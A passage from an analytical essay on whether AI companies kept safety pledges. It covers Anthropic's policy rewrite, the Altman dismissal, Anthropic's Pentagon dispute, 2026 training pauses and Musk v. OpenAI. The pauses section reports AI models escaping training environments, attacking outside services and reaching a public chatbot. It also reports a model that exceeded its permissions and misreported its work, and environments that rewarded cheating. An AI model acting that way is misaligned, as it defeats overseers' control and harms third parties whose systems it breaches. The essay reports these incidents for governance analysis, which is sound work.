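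Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. On biological weapons, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and ended after stronger models had come out. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

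Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others went on, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead".

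Critics replied that the original pledge was meant to hold under exactly that pressure. Intense competition was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic had mentioned rivals' dangerous models in its footnote. Some critics felt betrayed, and others said they had never believed the pledge. Defenders answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might. Anthropic had indeed never promised to leave the policy unchanged, but the only loosening it described in 2023 was for an extreme emergency, and ordinary commercial competition is a much weaker reason.

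The argument against pausing alone deserves more weight than it gets from critics who accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise. If a pause would only give the lead to a less careful company, keeping the promise could defeat its purpose. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, and any leading company could use the same reasoning at any time. A safeguard that applies only when rivals adopt it too requires little more than what companies' incentives would already lead them to do.

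Anthropic dropped the pledge after 29 months, under the leaders who had made it and nine months before the company's shares began trading. A change of owners or leaders therefore doesn't explain why the pledge failed. Competition and the difficulty of writing rules for systems that did not yet exist explain it better.

### Smaller changes that moved the rules

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the smaller revisions affected its obligations too. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the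 shorter interval had forced staff to rush.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level before reaching the current one. In May 2025, the same month it activated its third level of security, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to withstand. Anthropic argued that such insiders added little to the risks in question. That may be correct, but Anthropic was poorly placed to judge how strict the rule should be when it was about to come under that rule itself.

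Anthropic kept changing the policy after version 3.0. The promises to delay apply to models that cross a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic first described as squeezing two years of progress into one. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. For example, if easy discoveries ran out and human researchers alone would advance half as fast as before, AI that doubled their speed would produce half of all progress without triggering either promise. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect a sudden acceleration.

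Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its formal promises do not cover. But in July it reduced the group entitled to see completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because the company had grown and some information was sensitive.

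According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others followed. Laws in California and New York now require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The practice of publishing these frameworks is therefore more secure than it was in 2023, although Anthropic's own framework no longer includes the original pledge to pause.

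### Meta's case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and still controls it, argued in July 2024 that open models were the best path for AI. Meta had just released a large model and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He said openness would make AI safer, spread its benefits, and stop power from concentrating in a few companies. His commercial reasons were that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

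A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, citing new safety concerns. In 2026 the company released both closed and open models. Meta had begun deciding product by product whether to release openly, without any change of owner or chief executive.

Zuckerberg never promised to release everything, and he said in 2024 that Meta would stop if a model's abilities made openness irresponsible, so the later closed releases did not clearly break his word. His original case for openness cited both public benefit and commercial advantage, so years of open releases could not show which mattered more. A founder who stays in control may still find that his original argument no longer suits the company.

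### Scoring companies against their pledges

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so researchers have also tried to score many companies on the same promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that companies began signing in July 2023, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and label AI-generated content. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored 16 companies on them, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

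The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights was a poor fit for them. The yes-or-no scoring also hides differences of degree. A developer can get full credit for advancing safety research by publishing some, even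 if it didn't give a team the computing power it had promised.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make more precise promises, tailored to their business, and provide evidence that outsiders can check. They also want companies to show whether a commitment changed what they did. Without that information, a company could score highly for doing what it already did before making the commitment.

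The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 relied more on judgment, with a panel of experts grading seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C, although OpenAI had led in the White House study. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The grades measure safety in general, so a company that kept all its promises could still get a poor grade if those promises were weak. The critics who assessed OpenAI's first year under its new structure checked its conduct against its agreement with California, which is closer to scoring particular promises, but they had already taken a side.

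### Whether revisable pledges are sounder

Anthropic now favours "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, which it sets out in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it grades its own progress towards them. The case for this approach is that nobody can write good detailed rules for technology that doesn't exist yet, and that a company facing an impossible rule will either break it or define it so loosely that compliance is easy. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels that loosely, but chose to rewrite the policy openly instead.

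By April 2026 Anthropic had completed two of the goals, one of which was to launch research projects on unconventional security methods. A third was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But none of these goals required Anthropic to give up a product or fall behind a rival, and the company itself judged whether it had met them.

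Anthropic says that its older, firmer policy from 2023 led it to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons requests, and that it could apply the third safety level at reasonable cost. The rigid pledge therefore worked while compliance was affordable, but Anthropic withdrew it before the more expensive levels came into force, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it then.

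Suppose a rigid promise to pause has a 30% chance of surviving until a dangerous moment and always causes a pause if it does, so the overall chance of a pause is 30%. A flexible promise has a 90% chance of surviving. If it survives and leads to a pause a quarter of the time, the overall chance is about 23%, but if it leads to a pause 40% of the time, the chance is 36%. Whether flexibility helps therefore depends on how leaders use their discretion when caution would set their company back. There is little evidence on that so far, although Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

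A rigid promise makes it easier to see when a company abandons it. Anthropic's pledge to pause had a definite meaning, so journalists could report in February 2026 that the company had dropped it. It would be harder to establish that the company had failed to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic partly compensates for this by keeping old versions of its policy and recording changes, and it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it.

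A company could commit to a result and leave the technical methods open to revision. For example, it might promise not to release a model until outside experts agree that the model does not substantially help people make biological weapons, and then update the tests as the science improves. This would have avoided Anthropic's trouble with its three-month testing interval. It would not have settled whether a company should keep its promise when rivals are careless.

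Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees therefore cannot veto a change, although they can veto the choice of an outside reviewer whose findings are supposed to inform it.

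## Conduct when keeping a promise was costly

A company loses almost nothing by publishing a promise or quietly editing one. Outsiders learn more from its conduct when keeping the promise would mean losing money, staff or time, because a company that did not mean the promise would probably give it up. Economists call acts that require such sacrifices costly signals.

Suppose half of all AI developers would make a real sacrifice to keep a founding promise and half would not. If 95% of the committed developers and 90% of the others publish a statement of principles, reading one should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the developer is committed from 50% to only 51%. Suppose instead that a large customer demands that a developer drop the promise, and 60% of the committed developers refuse but only 10% of the others do. A refusal should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%, and giving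 in should lower it to 31%. But if refusing also wins good publicity, perhaps 40% of the uncommitted developers would refuse too, and a refusal would then raise the estimate only to 60%.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's promise that a nonprofit board would put its mission above its investors' interests was at stake in November 2023. Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's board managed the whole business, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote on the board. It had six members, so any four could dismiss the chief executive.

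Four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November. According to Znews' *Cuộc họp 15 phút sa thải Sam Altman*, a Vietnamese account of the day, Altman joined a video call at noon with three outside directors and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who read him the announcement of his dismissal. Less than half an hour later, Sutskever told Greg Brockman that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as president. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this had hindered its work. India Today NE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sacked after board ''loses confidence in his ability'* reported that the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

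Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In the letter, the staff accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with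 the mission".

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever and two outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat.

The directors had the formal power to remove Altman, but their decision lasted only five days. Staff and money seem to have overridden the board's formal control. Microsoft's offer meant that nearly all of OpenAI's employees could leave together without losing their livelihoods, which gave them the kind of power described by resource dependence theory. Some probably signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman and others to protect the share sale, but the effect on the board was the same.

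One could also argue that the power worked as designed and the directors misused it. No court or shareholder overturned the dismissal, and the directors could legally have refused to reverse it. But they had given the public only one vague reason and had not prepared the staff or Microsoft. According to Moguldom's *AI Safety Advocate*, Toner later said that they told almost nobody except their lawyers beforehand because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them. Her account explains the secrecy before the dismissal, but not why the directors explained so little afterward.

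Toner gave her fullest account in 2024, about six months after the letter. In Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*, she says the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also says he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two executives had brought the board screenshots of what they described as lying and manipulation. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

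A better explanation might have kept some employees on the directors' side. But Microsoft's job offers would still have stood and the shares would have been no less valuable, so the first reading seems closer to the truth. The board could dismiss Altman at any time, but it could keep him out only if enough people were willing to work for someone else. The OpenAI Foundation's power since 2025 to appoint and remove the company's directors is limited in the same way, because using it successfully would depend on enough people being willing to keep the company running afterwards.

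The five days are weaker evidence about safety than about control. The board complained about Altman's honesty, and nobody has shown that it had to choose between a profitable product and a safe one. Toner said in a 2023 interview, quoted in Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*, that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". But she and Altman also had a personal dispute. In October 2023, he had objected to a paper she co-wrote, which argued that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to hurry, and had sought support for removing her from the board.

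### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is over the company's refusal to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The purpose in its founding certificate, to benefit humanity in the long term, does not mention either use. Its leaders set these limits by applying that purpose to one powerful customer.

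According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government users. In September 2025 the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. The company was therefore willing to give up a good deal under pressure, so the episode shows only whether it would keep the limits it cared about most.

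In late February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand. He accepted that the military must make operational decisions, and argued that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term officials had traditionally used for foreign adversaries. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025.

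Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What the court took it to cover | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate how a system works, whatever their motive |
| Ruling | August 2026: the label was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the label stands, by two votes to one |
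| View of the government's motive | It punished Anthropic for its public criticism | It acted on Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms |

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin, in the San Francisco case, wrote that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held them irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces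 its own restrictions.

The Pentagon had practical reasons for concern. Commanders who cannot predict when a model will refuse a lawful order have reason to want a different one, whatever they think of the supplier's ethics. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article sympathetic to the department, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work.

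Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the department can keep removing Claude from its systems, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

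OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within a day of the administration's move against Anthropic. It accepted lawful use as the general standard, but said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Press reports said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also accepted the lawful-use standard. OpenAI and Anthropic claimed nearly the same limits, but Anthropic refused to let those limits depend on the government's view of what is lawful. This refusal is good evidence of a commitment because close competitors under similar pressure chose differently.

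Anthropic may still have acted out of self-interest. It recruits researchers who care about the risks of AI, and it could have lost some of them by giving in. Amodei also argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets, and an ordinary manufacturer might refuse to supply a product for a use in which it expected the product to fail. That reason fits the limit on weapons well but does not explain the limit on surveillance, because the worry there was that the technology would work.

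Anthropic may also have expected the department to back down. But it kept both limits after Hegseth imposed the sanctions, and again after it lost in the appeals court, when it knew much more about the consequences. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it particular reason to avoid a fight with the government. This makes the dispute the clearest case so far in which an AI developer's stated principle changed an expensive decision. However, the company's founders made that decision, so it does not show what their successors would do.

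Only days earlier, under the same leaders, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause training. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue for a principle but not to fall behind its competitors. Refusing the Pentagon lost it some customers but left it free to keep building better models, whereas a long pause could have left it behind the leading developers.

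The refusal limited what Anthropic would sell, but the Pentagon can get similar work from other suppliers. The appeals court has also made such limits riskier to keep. Anthropic argues that the court took a law about hostile foreign actors and read it so broadly that it could apply to "every government contractor". If the ruling stands, a developer that builds ethical limits into its models risks losing the defence market as well as the disputed contract. Its next chief executive will know this when deciding whether to keep those limits.

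### Training pauses and a shelved model

In 2026 both companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons. Most of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards for success.

| When | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
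| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

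OpenAI's promise came from its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. The agents that escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release.

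OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Smaller training runs continued during the pause. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

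The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, found a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after its own agents had tried to break out of the strengthened environments and it had fixed the flaws they found.

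These two pauses look mainly like responses to security failures. Almost any company whose product had broken into other organisations' computers would stop to find out why, if only to avoid lawsuits. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had not been monitoring all of its training runs with tools before the attack, and it extended the monitoring afterwards. This suggests that it took the extra precautions because of the attack rather than its written principles.

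Outside pressure could also explain some of OpenAI's restraint. It was preparing to go public, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the pause was a real effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he also argued that more researchers would have left without it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that Toner saw the pause as a positive sign. She takes pacing to mean that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. On that view, OpenAI's motive matters less than whether it takes enough time. But the motive still matters for predicting its conduct in 2032, because the pressure may have gone by then.

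GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the September incident, so OpenAI's decision to shelve it is harder to explain as a reaction to an escape. In internal tests, the model carried on with tasks without asking for permission and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Here the trade-off was partly between a model that persists with difficult work and one that stays within its instructions.

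OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month, but it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. It will also use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so it lost only part of its investment. Business customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel as well as a safety reason. OpenAI was also under scrutiny that week over agents that had targeted US government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight.

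OpenAI had delayed models before its latest restructuring. The newsletter mtslive points out that it held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when it was a nonprofit, and spent seven months testing GPT-4 before release, when it was a capped-profit company. Its willingness to delay a release has therefore lasted through two changes of legal form. In 2026 it stopped training for the first time, though models that could attack other companies during training were also new that year. The new structure evidently did not prevent OpenAI from stopping, but whether it helped is unknown, because OpenAI's announcements of 18 August and 1 September do not mention the Foundation's safety committee, which has the power to halt a release.

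Anthropic and OpenAI behaved more alike than their public statements suggested. In August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and, more briefly, its cyber evaluations. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

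The April freeze is better evidence of a commitment at Anthropic because it came three months before these incidents became public, and so was not a response to the pressure that followed. The company had found that some environments rewarded models for cheating and that it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt its checks, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. At the same time, to improve security, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

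Anthropic also had commercial reasons for this work. A model that learns to cheat is a worse product, and criminals or foreign governments might try to steal a powerful one. The freeze stopped changes to the environments but did not stop all training. Anthropic described the freeze only in August, when it had an interest in showing that it had been careful before the incidents.

A company can be sincerely willing to stop and still carry on because its tests miss the danger. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as what later occurred. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, but the UK's AI Security Institute then found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI also resumed training in October on its own judgment. Later that month the evaluators METR and Redwood Research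 said they had found several weaknesses in its internal systems and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Conflicts that stay private

These episodes come from two companies over three years, and they are known because they became public. A company cannot hide dismissing its chief executive or suing the government, but outsiders may never learn that a manager cut a week from a safety test to meet a launch date.

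Companies also choose which of their sacrifices to disclose. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model after seeing signs of cheating, and outsiders learned of it from Anthropic six months later. If a company faced 20 conflicts in a year and kept its promise in ten of them, it might publicise five of those ten, while only one of the ten broken promises leaked. Outsiders would then see promises kept in five cases out of six. Leaks could also distort the record in the other direction, because journalists have more reason to report a broken promise than a kept one.

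Even when a private conflict becomes public, outsiders may be unable to judge it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The researchers say it dismissed them for raising safety concerns, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI relies on its own internal investigation.

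## Court evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft, filed in August 2024, produced the fullest record so far of what an AI developer's founders wanted and told one another, because each side could demand the other's emails and question its executives under oath. It did not produce a ruling on whether the founders had broken their promises.

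### What Musk claimed

In a charitable trust, someone holds property and must use it for a charitable purpose. The judge in the case, Gonzalez Rogers (2026), writes in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the giver must show an intention to create a trust, the trust must contain property, and its purpose must be charitable.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its office rent. He claimed that these gifts and the founders' messages had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI breached it by becoming a closed, profit-seeking business. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI and its leaders had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense, and that Microsoft had knowingly assisted the breach of trust. He had started with 26 claims, but by the trial only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment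 remained against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

Under the law, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. Musk testified that he had attached two terms to his gifts: OpenAI would be open source, meaning that anyone could use its technology, and it would remain a nonprofit.

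OpenAI (2025) denied this in its request for judgment without a trial. It said Musk had placed no restrictions on the money, and its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts. Musk had given mostly through donor-advised funds, where donors can recommend grants but not dictate them, so OpenAI argued that he had surrendered any legal interest in the money. At the trial, OpenAI maintained that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

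Both sides could cite OpenAI's founding certificate. In the 2015 document, OpenAI said that it was not organised for anyone's private gain and would seek to open source its technology "when applicable", a qualifier that left it a lot of discretion. In April 2020, OpenAI amended the certificate to say that it would seek only to "distribute" the technology, again when applicable.

In March 2025 the judge refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves. In January 2026 she sent the main claims to trial. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party opposing a ruling without trial, so her order shows only that Musk had a case to argue.

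### What the founders wrote

The exhibits from 2015 show that the founders broadly agreed on OpenAI's purpose. They thought that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. According to one early exhibit, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world".

By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for its work. OpenAI received about $133 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, compared with the $1 billion it had announced. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk insisted that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but he also wanted control. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused.

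In September 2017, during this argument, Musk emailed the others telling them either to leave and start something themselves or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through a board member who worked for Musk.

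Brockman's private notes from the same months are the most damaging exhibits for OpenAI. In September he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that if they adopted one three months after saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

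Gonzalez Rogers said the notes could suggest an intention to deceive. They could also have been written by someone who was undecided and did not want to make a promise he might break. OpenAI announced its for-profit partnership sixteen months later, not three, and in January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. But people tend to be franker in private notes than in messages to a donor, and these show that the second-ranking executive's support for the nonprofit form was already weak when OpenAI was less than two years old.

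Some of the evidence concerned Altman's candour. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified about their decision to dismiss him in 2023, and Musk argued that the board had noticed the same kind of deception he complained of. There was a more specific example in the documents. In March 2019 Altman wrote to Musk that investors in the new partnership understood they "should never expect a profit". OpenAI's representative later testified that the partnership's profit cap was "north of $250 billion". Altman may have meant only that the investment was very risky, but the judge found no evidence that he had told Musk either how high the cap was or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

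The case also revealed contract terms that OpenAI had never published. The table shows what Microsoft could receive under each of its three main investments.

| Agreed | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6, then rising |

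The cap on new money therefore fell, as OpenAI had said it would, and the cap on the largest investment included annual increases, as reported. After ten increases, that cap would have reached about $370 billion. The increases lend some support to the view that the nonprofit gave up less in October 2025 than a fixed cap would imply, but they also mean OpenAI had already weakened the cap in 2023, when few outsiders could know.

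Microsoft's emails helped Musk. In March 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft whose stated aims included removing the nonprofit from formal control. OpenAI publicly announced such a plan almost three years later.

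### Whether there was a single commitment

Each side drew on real documents and sworn testimony but left out whatever was inconvenient. Musk's lawyers stressed the assurances and Brockman's notes, while OpenAI's lawyers stressed the fight over control, Musk's Tesla proposal and his later founding of a competitor, xAI. Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

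If the founders wanted different things, later leaders may have had no single commitment to preserve. The founders shared the aim of public benefit, but it was too general to settle any of their disputes. Their agreement on the nonprofit form broke down within two years. Musk's attachment to that form is also doubtful, since he was willing to put OpenAI inside Tesla, which he ran. For estimating how quickly such promises fail, OpenAI's first serious failure is probably best dated to the autumn of 2017, when the founders still had control and Microsoft had not yet invested. The expected need for investors caused that failure, rather than investors themselves.

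The public promise mattered despite the founders' private doubts, because donors gave money and researchers took jobs based on what OpenAI said it was. Twelve former employees made a similar argument in April 2025, in a brief they asked the court to accept in support of Musk's case. They argued that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's strategy, that its leaders had used this to recruit staff, and that ending it would violate the mission. They opposed the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI dropped the month after they filed. Several were already public critics of OpenAI, so they may not have spoken for colleagues who stayed, but they knew firsthand what managers had told staff.

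OpenAI's nonprofit form also kept its legal force regardless of what Brockman or Altman privately wanted, since it was the basis on which the attorneys general intervened in 2025.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours before reaching a unanimous verdict, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They found that Musk had sued too late.

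The verdict form required jurors to decide first whether each claim was filed in time, and if they found a claim late, they considered it no further. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) states the result in its title. The court therefore did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI breached one, or whether anybody was unjustly enriched. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors answered no question about Musk's motives. They also did not accept his claim that OpenAI's leaders had stolen a charity.

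The jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision. She accepted the verdict at once and formally adopted it on 20 May. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she said substantial evidence supported the verdict and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

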